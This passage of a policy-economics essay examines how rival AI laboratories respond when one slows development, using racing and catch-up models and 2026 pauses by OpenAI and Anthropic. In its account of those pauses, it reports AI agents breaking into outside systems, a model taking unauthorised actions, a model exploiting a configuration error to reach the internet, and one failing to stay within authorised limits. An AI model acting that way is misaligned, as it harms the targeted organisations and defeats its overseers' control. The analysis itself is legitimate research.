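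Restraint probably explains only a small part of the switching in 2026. Anthropic made its largest gains in the first half of the year, before either company's summer pauses, and both companies gained business customers from June to October. Quality and price fit the timing better, and the uninstalls were about politics. But customers have not yet faced a pause that lasted through two or three generations of competitors' models. If they did, far more of them would probably leave, because a much better model would be worth the few weeks of engineering work needed to switch.

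## How competitors set their own pace when one laboratory slows

Even if a slowing developer keeps all its staff, chips and customers, its competitors may change their pace. Some may speed up because first place is now within reach. Others may slow down because they are less afraid of being beaten and can spend longer on testing. Some may carry on as before, perhaps because they can't tell how much the developer has slowed.

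A laboratory that already uses all its chips can slow down whenever it likes, but speeding up is difficult. Until more chips arrive, it can expand its research only by taking compute from customers or from safety work.

### A prize that a catastrophe would destroy

Gan's racing model extends his 18-month scenario for a single laboratory to three laboratories racing to build an AI that surpasses human scientists. Each laboratory chooses a fixed share of its compute to spend on capability research. As before, 5% goes to safety research and the rest to serving customers. The race takes 18 months if all three laboratories spend 50% on capability research.

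Each laboratory tries to maximise:

chance of no catastrophe × discount for arriving late × (B + Π × chance of winning the prize)

B is the value of any surviving laboratory, and Π is the extra value of becoming the commercial leader. A catastrophe at one laboratory destroys the value of all three. Each month of head start raises a laboratory's odds of winning against a given rival by about 8%, so a laboratory that arrives a year ahead of two tied rivals wins 55% of the time, compared with a third if all three arrive together. Gan calls this sensitivity κ and sets it at 0.075 a month.

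Slower research gives safety research more time, so in this model an extra month of delay reduces the total risk. Gan works out how large the reduction must be before a racing laboratory accepts the delay, and calls this the hurdle:

hurdle = Nr + κ(N − 1)π

Here N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, and π is the prize's share of the whole industry's value, Π ÷ (Π + NB). With three laboratories, r = 0.25% and π = 0.5, the hurdle is 0.75% + 7.5%, or about 8.3% a month. These percentages measure cumulative hazard, a running total of risk that equals 1.39 when the probability of catastrophe is 75%.

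A common rule that slows all three laboratories together has a hurdle of only 0.25%. A laboratory that slows alone reduces only its own third of the risk, so the benefit has to be three times as large to justify the same delay. Its odds of winning the contest also fall, which they would not under a common rule, and this accounts for most of the difference between the two hurdles.

Gan didn't measure any of this. He chose κ so that 50% would be each laboratory's best choice, and took the 75% probability of catastrophe at full speed from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

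### When restraint spreads to rivals

When one laboratory slows a little, each of its rivals becomes slightly more likely to win. Gan shows that the rivals then slow down too if

Π/B > N(N − 2)

and speed up if Π/B is smaller. Extra speed shifts the odds most when two laboratories are neck and neck. If one of three drops back, the other two get closer to that situation, which is a reason to go faster. But each of them can also expect to win more often than before, so it has less left to gain and more to lose in a catastrophe. Caution wins if the prize is large compared with what a laboratory would be worth without it.

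With two laboratories, the rival always slows. With three, the rivals slow only if the prize is worth more than three times B. The threshold rises to eight times B with four laboratories and 15 times with five. One laboratory's restraint is therefore more likely to make the others speed up when there are more of them. But they may have no room to speed up, because in Gan's main scenario four or five laboratories would already be putting 95% of their compute into research, the most the model allows.

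Gan sets the prize at exactly three times B, so his three laboratories are right on the boundary and a small restraint has no effect on rivals. A large one does slow them:

| Slowing laboratory's research share | Rivals' research share | Catastrophe probability | Catastrophe probability if all three adopt the slower share | Implied leakage rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 46% | 68% | 52% | −0.15 |
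| 5% | 44% | 65% | 40% | −0.18 |
| 0.06% | 35% | 57% | 6% | −0.34 |

The leakage rates follow from Gan's square-root assumption but are not his own figures. They compare the pace that rivals lose with the pace that the slowing laboratory gives up.

In the last row, one laboratory almost stops. Each of the other two then has nearly an even chance of winning, which lowers their hurdle from 8.3% to about 7.5%. The benefit of delay changes only gradually with the research share in this range, so this small fall in the hurdle moves their best choice from 50% to 35%.

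The probability of catastrophe falls by 18 points, from 75% to 57%. If the rivals had stayed at 50%, it would have fallen to about 61%, so 14 of the 18 points come from the laboratory that stopped and only four from its rivals' response. The 18-point fall is about a quarter of what a common rule would achieve. The first laboratory finishes after about 20 months instead of 18, a small delay given that a third of the industry has practically shut down.

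No staff, chips or customers change hands in this model. Each laboratory's compute grows at the same rate whatever the others do, and revenue from customers doesn't affect its choices. So the competitors' response is separate from the transfers of inputs and money described earlier, and could cancel them out. In the earlier example of three equal laboratories, two competitors took up 60 of the 100 units of compute that the third gave up, and the leakage rate was 28%. If they also cut research's share of their compute by three tenths, as Gan's rivals do, the rate would be about −9%. Competitors might instead go as fast as they can. If Gan's two rivals raised their research share from 50% to 95%, leakage would be about 78% even without extra chips, but the rivals would have to stop serving customers.

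In Gan's model, an industry of three laboratories would put 50% of compute into research. If one laboratory leaves and each remaining laboratory's own hazard stays the same, the hurdle for those two is again about 7.5%, and they would choose roughly 35%. Gan's own figure for two laboratories is only 11%, because he holds the industry's total hazard fixed, which makes each laboratory responsible for half of it instead of a third.

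The results depend heavily on κ and on the level of risk. If κ were half as large, the three laboratories would put about 8% of their compute into research, and if it were twice as large, 95%. If racing carried a 25% risk of catastrophe instead of 75%, the value of a month's delay at a 50% research share would be only 1.7%. If the risk were below about 12%, no value of κ would make a 50% research share the best choice. Gan notes that surveys of AI researchers give median risk estimates of 5–10%, although those estimates don't assume an all-out race. Company leaders who privately believe such figures would have much less reason to slow down when a competitor does.

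### Firms that can respond as they go

In Gan's model, each laboratory chooses a research share once and keeps it. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, Fudenberg and Koh (2026) model two firms that can change speed at any moment. Safety advances steadily in the background, but more slowly than the firms can at full speed. Once the more capable firm gets ahead of safety, both firms risk a disaster that would end their profits.

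Their main result is that both firms race when the danger from racing is low and hold back when it is high. In between, either outcome is possible, depending on what each firm expects the other to do. For two level firms with a constant hazard rate, pacing together pays better than racing together once that rate exceeds (1 − g)(α − β). Here g is the speed of safety progress as a share of full speed, and α − β is how fast each firm's profits would grow if both went at full speed. If profits would grow by 10% a year and safety progresses at 60% of full speed, pacing is better for both when the hazard rate exceeds 4% a year.

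In the pacing equilibrium, the firm that is behind always goes at full speed until it catches up, while the leader may pause to wait for safety or for its rival. The leader's pause does not change the follower's speed, so leakage is 0. Once the two are level, both may hold back. A laboratory that pauses with a six-month lead might therefore see no response for six months, and could not infer from this whether its rival would eventually cooperate.

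Cooperation is harder when firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh consider a case in which a firm's new capabilities become visible only when it deploys them, after a fixed delay. A longer delay lets a firm build a bigger lead before its rival can respond, so the firm has more reason to break an understanding with that rival. Frontier developers use unreleased AI models internally, which makes this case more realistic than the one without a delay.

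The two papers reach different conclusions about how better safety research affects the race. Fudenberg and Koh find that faster safety progress favours pacing, because firms can stay in step with it without slowing as much. In Gan's model, better safety research makes racing laboratories go faster. If safety research became 25% more productive, they would raise their research share from 50% to 61% and lose about a quarter of the safety gain. A developer that makes safety discoveries during a pause and publishes them might therefore encourage restraint or remove a reason for it. I expect Gan's effect to matter more among companies that are already racing, and Fudenberg and Koh's to matter more among companies that have some understanding with each other.

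Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn's *The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (2026) is less informative about how competitors respond, because each developer in its model makes a single decision and can't revise it, as Fudenberg and Koh point out. Its main finding, in Gan's summary, is that splitting a fixed pool of resources among more developers leads them to put a larger share of it into speed. Conversely, if one developer left and the others absorbed all its resources, they might put a smaller share of the total into speed. Input leakage would then be 100%, but the leakage rate would be lower.

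### OpenAI's pauses and the model it held back

After the Hugging Face break-in in July, OpenAI first stopped running frontier models in its research clusters for any work that let them execute code or reach the internet. It then assessed each workload before letting it resume, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026). In early August it also paused any work on Astra that didn't meet its new security requirements, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reports.

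OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. According to ARY News' *OpenAI slows advanced AI development after cyberattack* (2026), the pause had ended when the company announced it on August 18, but much of the work on Astra was still suspended. The largest run stayed on hold for another ten days. Smaller training runs and evaluations continued, and OpenAI moved safety and alignment work into its newly secured systems first. Heath's *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (2026) also reports that the company shifted resources towards safety.

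OpenAI admitted that the new standards had caused significant costs and delays to its frontier research. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Slams the Brakes as Meta Floors the Gas* quotes the company as saying it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling". Outlook Business' *OpenAI Tightens AI Testing After Rogue Agent Hacking Incidents* reports that Mia Glaese, who helps lead OpenAI's research, told reporters the company would meet higher safety standards even when this affected its pace. GPT-6 Astra still came out in September, so the slowdown can't have delayed it long.

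The next pause was shorter but stopped more of the company's work. On September 20 a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning and internal inference for its frontier models and resumed both on October 1, after 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. Without internal inference, researchers couldn't use the strongest models as assistants, which probably slowed projects unrelated to the paused training.

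During those 11 days, OpenAI used some of the compute for security tests, in which teams of AI agents tried to break out of its research systems and found previously unknown flaws. The company did not disclose the restart until October 23, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026). For three weeks, competitors that relied on its public statements would have thought it was still paused.

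Meanwhile OpenAI had decided not to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October as planned. According to Reuters, the Wall Street Journal reported on September 28 that the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised limits in internal tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published on November 18, confirms that the company held the model back and says its new requirements slow releases. OpenAI now reviews a model's safety before its own employees use it for practical work, and again before customers do. A model that fails only the second review can still speed up research inside the company, but one that fails the first is much less useful to it.

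### Anthropic's two slowdowns

Anthropic paused some training of unreleased models for several weeks in the summer. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that the pause followed two incidents disclosed in late July, including one in which Claude Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions. Anthropic's August 31 post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, says the company paused its riskier reinforcement learning environments and stopped external tests of its models' hacking abilities.

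On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had delayed pre-training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted better protection against theft of the model and better alignment, meaning that the model reliably does what its developers intend. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him as writing that no incident had prompted the delay. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart.

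Rojas (2026) notes in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* that Anthropic's existing models stayed on sale. But Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that the company also paused general releases of new frontier models until it gets better at detecting misuse. Anthropic must now wait 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier to help with research on its successors, except for safety research. The pre-training delay could last beyond January if Anthropic isn't satisfied with its progress.

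The staff who moved to safety and security stayed within the company. Mathur reports that Anthropic first reassigned dozens of technical employees, mainly from reinforcement learning, pre-training and inference, and then moved more than 100 others, including senior technical leaders. A hundred people are about 2% of Anthropic's workforce, but they must be a much larger share of the teams that make its models stronger. Their reassignment could slow research for longer than the six weeks.

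The later start also has a small advantage. If Anthropic's compute keeps doubling every six months, as its spending on compute recently did, it will have about 17% more in January than six weeks earlier. It could use some of the extra compute to make up for lost time.

### What competitors did meanwhile

Google kept releasing models, bringing out four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and November 18, according to Freedom Bunker. Google says the last of them, Neon, ranks first on a public index of coding agents run by Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models. The best publicly available coding agent therefore seems to have improved while OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic delayed its next pre-training run.

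This doesn't show that Google sped up in response. Frontier models take months to develop, so Google had almost certainly started work on these four before OpenAI's September pause. Google might have brought a release forward to win customers while its competitors had less to offer. That would change when customers got the model, but the research behind it would have happened anyway.

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of xAI all backed Amodei's September call to pace the frontier, according to Fudenberg and Koh. A laboratory can support a slower pace for everyone and still go fast while there is no common rule. Laboratories in Gan's model have a reason to do both, because a common rule makes them better off, but each would gain by speeding up again if the rule were only a promise.

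On September 29, Google, Meta, xAI, OpenAI, Anthropic and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. They agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board oversight, but the accord is voluntary and sets no limit on how fast they develop AI. Gan argues that it therefore leaves the incentive to race as strong as before.

There is less evidence about how Meta and xAI changed their research plans. PYMNTS presented Meta in August as speeding up while OpenAI slowed down, but Meta could have been following plans made long before. Neither xAI nor the leading Chinese developers appear to have announced a comparable pause. Chinese developers probably had little reason to slow down. Amodei estimates that they are up to 6–12 months behind, and in Fudenberg and Koh's model a follower goes at full speed whether or not the leader pauses.

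### Why these pauses don't reveal a leakage rate

The clearest apparent response to a pause came in August, when OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down. This looks like negative leakage, but it is also the hardest case to interpret, because each company had just discovered that its own agents had broken into other organisations' systems and gave that as a reason. They might have paused in the same weeks even if neither had known about the other.

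Most of the slowdowns also became public only after they had started, and some only after they had ended:

| What slowed | When | When the public learned of it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's reinforcement learning on models intended for release | two weeks, over by August 18 | August 18 |
| OpenAI's largest training run | on hold until August 28 | August 18 |
| Some of Anthropic's training | several weeks in the summer | August 31 |
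| OpenAI's frontier training and internal inference | September 20 to October 1 | by September 25; restart disclosed October 23 |
| Release of GPT-6.1 Astra | planned for October, then held back | September 28 |
| Anthropic's next pre-training run | November to at least January | November 30 |

A competitor can't respond to a pause that it hasn't heard about. It may hear rumours before an announcement, but changing a research plan also takes time. OpenAI's September pause had less than a week left when it became public. In Gan's model, rivals know that the slowing laboratory will keep to its lower research share for the whole race, so even if the model is right, it doesn't imply that Google should have slowed down for 11 days in September.

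A response this small would be impossible to see in public indexes. Suppose again that the time horizon of AI agents doubles every seven months, so that it normally grows by about 15% in six weeks. If a rival cut its research share from 50% to 35% at once, as in Gan's most extreme case, its pace would fall by 16%. Its horizon would then grow by about 12%, ending up about 2% shorter than it would otherwise have been. Even if the horizon doubled twice as fast, the difference would be only about 4%, which one good or bad model release could easily hide.

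Neon's first place on the coding index is even less informative about pace, because a ranking shows which model is ahead but not how much better it is than the best model would have been without the pauses. The progress the slowing developer gave up is just as uncertain, and it affects the leakage rate. Even if competitors gain the same amount, a two-week pause that delays a release by three days has a very different leakage rate from one that delays it by a month.

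Figures on how competitors use their compute would be more useful than another index. Anthropic's stock market filing gives its spending on research and on customers for each half-year. If every frontier developer published such figures monthly, researchers could see whether competitors moved compute into or out of research after one developer announced a long pause. Researchers would still have to separate the response to the pause from the effects of other events, such as a new model or a shared security scare, but they would be measuring the choice that Gan's model is about.

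## What followers lose when the leader stops

A company that trails the leader gets some of its progress from the leader's work, so if the leader stops, the follower may slow down even while it tries to speed up. This differs from the racing model, in which rivals chose to slow down.

### How knowledge reaches followers

Published papers show followers which methods work. Even without a paper, a new model proves that something is possible, so followers know which line of research to put their compute into. Followers can also use distillation, which means sending another company's model huge numbers of prompts and training their own model on the answers. Google has long complained about this, according to Fast Company Middle East. Staff who change jobs bring methods with them, and thieves can take methods or the model itself.

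A pause in training affects these flows differently from a decision to withhold a finished model:

| Source of knowledge | Leader stops training | Leader keeps training but withholds its new model |
|---|---|---|
| Published methods | Papers on earlier work still appear, then run out | Papers can continue |
| Proof that something works | No new results | Only what the leader announces or staff reveal |
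| Distillation | Continues from models on sale | Continues from older models only |
| Hired staff | Continues, but their knowledge ages | Continues, and some know how the new model works |
| Theft | Existing models and methods remain exposed | The new model is exposed too |

Followers can still learn from a leader for a while after it stops training. They can keep distilling its best model until they match it, and papers that DeepMind has held back for six months would come out during a pause.

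Withholding a model could produce very negative leakage rates, because the leader gives up little progress while followers lose the chance to distil the model. *America First*, an essay on whether the United States could slow AI progress alone, suggests that American companies might slow followers and keep their lead by withholding models. That works only if they can prevent theft. American companies are far from secure against foreign governments, according to the AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, so China might get a powerful model soon after an American company builds it. A pause that gave companies time to improve their security could therefore leave them with a larger lead later.

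### A model of catching up

In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan models a leader and a follower separated by a capability gap G. The follower's own research adds a fixed amount of progress a each month. Diffusion adds a fixed share δ of the gap, so a follower that is far behind has more to copy:

follower's speed = a + δG

When the leader stops, the gap shrinks at exactly this speed. If it was G₀ when the leader stopped, then after t months it is:

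G(t) = (G₀ + a/δ) × e^(−δt) − a/δ

The follower has caught up when G(t) is zero. Solving for t gives the catch-up time:

T* = ln(1 + δG₀/a) ÷ δ

The raw lead is how many months ago the leader stood where the follower stands now. If the follower was keeping pace before the stop, both were moving at speed a + δG₀, so the raw lead is G₀ ÷ (a + δG₀). Let u = δG₀/a, the ratio of diffusion to own research at the moment of the stop. Then:

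T* ÷ raw lead = (1 + u) × ln(1 + u) ÷ u

Without diffusion, u is zero and the ratio is 1, so a follower six months behind needs six months to catch up. Diffusion makes catching up take longer, because the follower has less to copy as it gets closer and must close the last part of the gap mostly through its own work.

Gan's main case has a raw lead of six months and a catch-up time of twelve. Catching up therefore takes twice as long as the lead, which requires u to be about 3.9. Before the leader stops, diffusion's share of the follower's progress is u ÷ (1 + u), or about 80%, so each month the follower makes 0.8 months' worth of progress by learning from the leader and 0.2 by its own research. Six months after the leader stops, the follower's pace has fallen to 45% of normal. When it draws level after twelve months, it has nobody left to copy and its pace is 20% of normal, all of it from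 its own research.

Gan's formulas imply a leakage rate, though he doesn't calculate one. In twelve months, the leader gives up twelve months' worth of progress and the follower makes six months' worth instead of twelve, so the leakage rate is −0.5. The table shows how the results for a six-month raw lead change with the importance of diffusion.

| Diffusion's share of the follower's progress | Catch-up time | Leakage rate at catch-up | Slowest pace at which the leader keeps its lead |
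|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.0 months | 0 | 100% of normal |
| 20% | 6.7 months | −0.10 | 80% |
| 40% | 7.7 months | −0.22 | 60% |
| 60% | 9.2 months | −0.35 | 40% |
| 80% | 12.1 months | −0.50 | 20% |

Most of the follower's loss from a short pause comes after the pause ends, when few people would think to look for it. With an 80% diffusion share, a two-month pause sets the follower back only about a week by the time it ends, a leakage rate of −0.12. When the leader resumes its old pace, the follower is closer behind than usual and has less to copy, so it drops back. Six months after the restart it is 1.2 months behind its original schedule. It eventually falls two months behind, the same delay as the leader's, and the leakage rate approaches −1.

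In Gan's fuller version, compute grows and better models speed up research. Diffusion's share there is 81%, and the follower closes 10.6% of the gap each month. Despite that large share, halving the diffusion rate through stronger protection against copying lengthens the catch-up time only from 12 months to 14.9, because the follower covers most of the last stretch through its own research.

In both versions, knowledge flows only from the leader to the follower. *America First* notes that Chinese laboratories pioneered several techniques that American ones now use. A leader that restarted after a long pause could probably recover some of its lost progress by learning from what its followers had found in the meantime.

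### A leader that slows down without stopping

If the leader continues at a slower steady pace ν, the gap moves towards:

G* = (ν − a) ÷ δ

The leader keeps its lead if it advances at least as fast as the follower does through its own research, because a follower that has nearly caught up has almost nothing left to copy. If ν is smaller than a, G* is negative, and the follower eventually overtakes the leader unless the leader reaches the final milestone first.

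If the leader halves its pace in the 80% case, its lead shrinks from six months' worth of normal progress to about 2.2 and stays there, while the follower gradually slows to half its old pace too. If the leader then stopped completely, the follower would catch up in 6.8 months instead of twelve. A leader that cut its pace to a tenth would lose its lead after about 16 months.

In the fuller version, the leader normally puts 50% of its compute into capability research, but it can keep its lead with about 0.86%. At 0.5%, the follower overtakes it after about 20 months. The threshold is so low partly because research pace rises only with the square root of compute, and partly because the follower's own research is slow, at 13% of the leader's full-speed pace at the same date and capability.

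A leader shouldn't plan on such a low threshold, because it depends heavily on diffusion. Gan also considers a follower that stays six months behind using only its own research, for which it needs 71% as much research capacity as the leader. By the same formula, the leader would have to keep about 25% of its compute in research to stay ahead of this follower.

### Where the six and twelve months come from

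In an August 2026 post, the AI Futures Project estimates that the United States leads China by about four to eight months and that China would need roughly a year to catch up if the United States halted. The group thinks catching up would take longer than the current lead because much of China's progress comes from distilling American models and using American algorithms. Both figures are judgments, and nobody has measured either one. The group spent "the better part of a week" on its proposals and calls them tentative.

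Gan took the middle of the four-to-eight-month range for the raw lead and worked backwards from the AI Futures Project's one-year catch-up estimate to get a diffusion share of 80%. That figure isn't evidence that China depends on American models, because the AI Futures Project assumed heavy dependence when it made the estimate. The result is also very sensitive to the lead. With a catch-up time of twelve months, diffusion's share is 94% if the raw lead is four months and 58% if it is eight.

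The estimate is also for a whole country halting. If only one American company stops, followers can still learn from the next best one. Suppose a second company is one month behind the first and continues at its normal pace. When the first company stops, a follower that was six months behind the best active developer is only five months behind, so in the 80% case its pace drops by about 13%. The gap then grows back to six months, which leaves the follower one month behind its old schedule, however long the first company's pause lasts. If the two leaders were level, the follower loses nothing. Followers probably lost very little knowledge from the pauses of 2026, because the leading American developers are close together.

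### How far behind the followers are

Open-weight models are useful for measuring followers' progress because their developers publish the trained parameters, so anyone can run and test them. In May 2026, Epoch AI found that the leading open-weight models had been four months behind the best closed ones on average since January, as measured by its Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many tests. The gap had widened slightly since October 2025, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). Many of the best open-weight models are Chinese. Epoch AI also found that Chinese models had been seven months behind American ones on average since 2023, with a range of four to 14 months.

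The lag on hacking tasks is similar or somewhat longer. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026. It performed about as well as Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 from February on narrow tasks, and about as well as Opus 4.5 from the previous November on longer exercises. AISI therefore put it four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for earlier open-weight models. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation agreed that GLM-5.2 was probably the best open-weight model at hacking when it came out, but judged it "significantly less capable" than the strongest closed American models. Epoch AI's list of its studies, *Open-weight models*, includes an October estimate that GLM-5.2's successor, GLM-5.3, was six to seven months behind.

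A longer lag in hacking could mean that followers learn less where leaders restrict access, because a competitor can't easily distil a skill from a model that refuses to help with it. But Epoch AI also found a lag of about seven months in understanding photographs of IKEA furniture assembly, a skill that no developer has much reason to protect. Followers may instead have worked less on both skills.

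Public tests probably make followers look closer to the leader than they are. *How far behind are open models?* found that the gap was almost twice as large on private tests, whose questions developers haven't seen. Outside companies may have caused some of that difference by running the open models badly for the private tests. Still, if the true lead were eight months instead of four, diffusion's share in Gan's twelve-month case would fall from 94% to 58%.

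Lambert (2026) points out in *Reading today's open-closed performance gap* that averages also hide differences between skills. In *Are Open Models Catching Up?*, Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3, another Chinese model, can do many of the coding and agent tasks that drove Anthropic's growth. A follower can be close behind on these tasks and much further behind on others.

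### Could followers have done it alone?

These lags measure the size of the lead but not how much followers depend on the leader. A six-month lag is consistent with every row of the earlier table, including the one with no diffusion.

Followers can reach old capabilities without copying anyone, because training gets cheaper. Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) call this the access effect in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*. Training an image classifier to 93% accuracy on a standard test cost more than $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. A company with a small budget could therefore wait for cheaper chips and better algorithms, then match what the leader had achieved earlier.

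The access effect alone seems too slow to explain why Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI) lags the leader by so little. In 2025 Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute as Z.ai and MiniMax combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Pilz and colleagues report that AI chips' performance per dollar doubled about every two years and that the compute needed for a given level of image recognition performance halved every nine months. At those rates, a company with a tenth of the leader's budget would need about 22 months to reach the leader's old level, or 14 months if it also doubled its spending every year. Both are much longer than Z.ai's actual lag.

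Diffusion could account for the difference, as could other factors. Algorithms for language models may have improved faster than those for image recognition, and Z.ai may use its chips more efficiently than Anthropic. Part of Anthropic's compute also serves customers, so its advantage in research is smaller than its advantage in total spending. The access effect also depends partly on the leader, because some of the better algorithms came from leading laboratories, so training costs might fall more slowly for everyone if the leaders stopped.

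If a follower has a tenth of the leader's research compute and pace rises with the square root of compute, its own research would give it about 32% of the leader's pace. It would need diffusion for the other 68% to keep up, and a six-month lead would then last about ten months after the leader halts. This estimate is rough because it counts all the follower's other advantages as diffusion, but it doesn't rely on the AI Futures Project's figure of twelve months.

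Individual models can be misleading too. Z.ai released GLM-5 six days after Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, and many people on social media called it a cut-price alternative. Fast Company Middle East notes that nobody has suggested it borrowed from Opus, and six days was probably too short to copy it. But Epoch AI's index scores GLM-5 at 146.6, compared with 155.3 for Opus 4.6 and 147.3 for OpenAI's o3 from April 2025. The scores have margins of error of several points, but GLM-5 appears close to what leaders had sold ten months earlier. Z.ai had plenty of time to learn from those older models, whether or not it did.

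Reports of distillation show that followers try to copy, but not how much they gain. The companies that complain about distillation are also competitors. Anthropic, for instance, argues in *Two scenarios for the US and China in 2028* that the United States should avoid making it easier for China to catch up. *America First* says that Kimi K3 definitely borrowed something from American models and cites independent researcher Gavin Leech's rough estimate of what contributed to its abilities. The essay's author doesn't know how confident Leech is in those numbers and calls the whole argument speculation.

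*America First* proposes measuring what share of each non-American release depends on the public capabilities of American models. A follower could measure part of this by training the same model twice, once with and once without text from leading models. The difference would show what distillation contributed, though both versions would benefit from published methods and staff who had worked for the leader.

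## One country holding back, and what export controls change

When a single company slows down, its researchers and customers can go to a domestic competitor. A national slowdown restricts those competitors too. If the United States held back, an OpenAI researcher couldn't carry on the same work at Anthropic, and neither company's customers could get a stronger model from Google. Foreign developers would gain only from the people, chips and money that crossed a border.

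### People and laboratories

Foreign researchers in the United States would be under the most pressure to leave. Someone on an H-1B work visa who loses a job generally has 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the country. A competitor can become the new sponsor when only one laboratory pauses, but when they all pause, none has much need for another capability researcher, so layoffs could send abroad people who would have preferred to stay. Laboratories that kept their staff employed on other work, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2026, would avoid most of these departures.

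Governments can make it harder for researchers to leave. The Wall Street Journal reported in early 2025 that Chinese authorities had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. Since October 2022, US citizens and permanent residents have needed a licence to help Chinese companies make the most advanced chips. A similar rule for AI research would keep many Americans out of Chinese laboratories. It could do little to stop a Chinese citizen from going home, and it wouldn't stop an American from joining a company in London or Paris unless it also covered allied countries.

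A whole laboratory can also leave the country. Manus, a Chinese start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025, and Meta agreed to buy it that December. The Chinese commerce ministry then began reviewing whether the deal complied with China's export rules. Manus had little hardware to move because it built its product on other companies' models, but a frontier laboratory would need space and power for a very large number of chips to move.

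Its models would be much easier to move, because a trained model is a file. In November 2026 the US Commerce Department scrapped its export-control category for model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). The category belonged to a Biden-era rule that the department had never enforced.

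The November rule also makes some countries less attractive for a laboratory to move to. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, but exempts recipients headquartered in the United States if they report monthly, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026). A laboratory that moved its headquarters to Singapore would lose the exemption.

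Some work could move abroad without anyone changing employer. If a slowdown law covered only research done on American soil, Google DeepMind's teams in London could carry on, and other American companies could expand their foreign offices. Extending the law to American companies' work abroad would close this gap, but it would also give those companies a reason to become foreign companies.

### Does work move to countries with laxer rules?

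When countries regulate AI differently, companies can put their work wherever the rules suit them. Lancieri (2025), in *AI regulation*, calls this regulatory arbitrage and draws on examples from competition policy, privacy law, intellectual property and cloud computing. He expects governments to weigh this risk against the problems caused by many incompatible sets of rules. Countries with similar interests may form clubs with common rules, although competition between governments will make this harder.

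Data centre work looks easy to move to countries with looser rules, because a company can send a computing job abroad over the internet. Schmid, Coroamă and colleagues (2025) studied whether strict carbon prices push AI computing abroad in *Carbon leakage in AI-driven data center growth?*, a report for the German Environment Agency. They estimated how much electricity AI uses and how much of the work could move, compared the locations of 22 large operators' data centres with the countries that price carbon, and interviewed experts.

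They concluded that leakage is probably moderate. Demand for AI is growing so fast that operators can pass higher electricity costs on to customers, and data-protection rules and companies' own climate targets keep some of the work in place. But they said leakage could increase if operators built too many data centres in places with dirty electricity, because those sites would have room for work from elsewhere.

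This conclusion rests on economic theory, since Schmid and colleagues didn't observe whether data centres moved. A ban on training would also create a far stronger incentive to move than a carbon price does. A carbon price raises only one of a data centre's costs, while a ban would leave a developer with no lawful way to continue at home. But the point about spare capacity applies to both, because a developer that wants to leave needs free machines abroad.

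In the United States, from August 2001, President George W. Bush allowed federal funding for research on human embryonic stem cells only if it used cell lines that already existed. Private and state funding remained legal. *Growing Stem Cells* (Furman, Murray and Stern, 2012) used citations to track research that built on earlier work, and compared trends before and after the policy. American output fell 35–40% below the expected level.

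Most of that shortfall came between 2001 and 2003. Output then recovered, mainly because of researchers at elite American institutions and Americans who worked with foreign partners. So the field didn't simply move abroad; scientists with other funding or good contacts found ways around the limit, sometimes through foreign laboratories. An American AI researcher could similarly contribute to a project abroad without emigrating.

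The 35–40% isn't a leakage rate. Calculating one would also require knowing how much foreign output rose because of the policy. The comparison with AI is also loose because Bush withdrew one source of money, while a national AI slowdown would bind private companies. Moving stem-cell work was also easier, since a laboratory costs far less than a cluster of 100,000 chips.

If a slowdown lasted a year or less, shortages of chips, power and skilled staff would probably keep most frontier work where it is. Over several years, countries with looser rules would have a better chance of attracting that work, because developers could build their next data centres there.

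### Customers

In June 2024, OpenAI told software developers in China that it would block their access to its models from July 9. Chinese companies, including Baidu, Alibaba and Zhipu AI, quickly offered them free tokens and help with switching. Those developers had little choice but to go to a local company, since Anthropic and Google didn't offer their models in China either.

The revenue at stake was probably small. OpenAI had never officially supported China, and Microsoft kept selling access to OpenAI's models to business customers there. Nobody has published how many developers switched or how much they spent afterwards, but the episode suggests that competitors can approach customers within days.

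An American slowdown would have a milder effect, because customers could keep their current models until a foreign one was clearly better. Even then, an American company could run a Chinese open-weight model for those customers and keep most of the revenue. Foreign developers would gain more from customers who wanted the newest foreign model and could get it only from its developer.

### Export controls when nobody slows down

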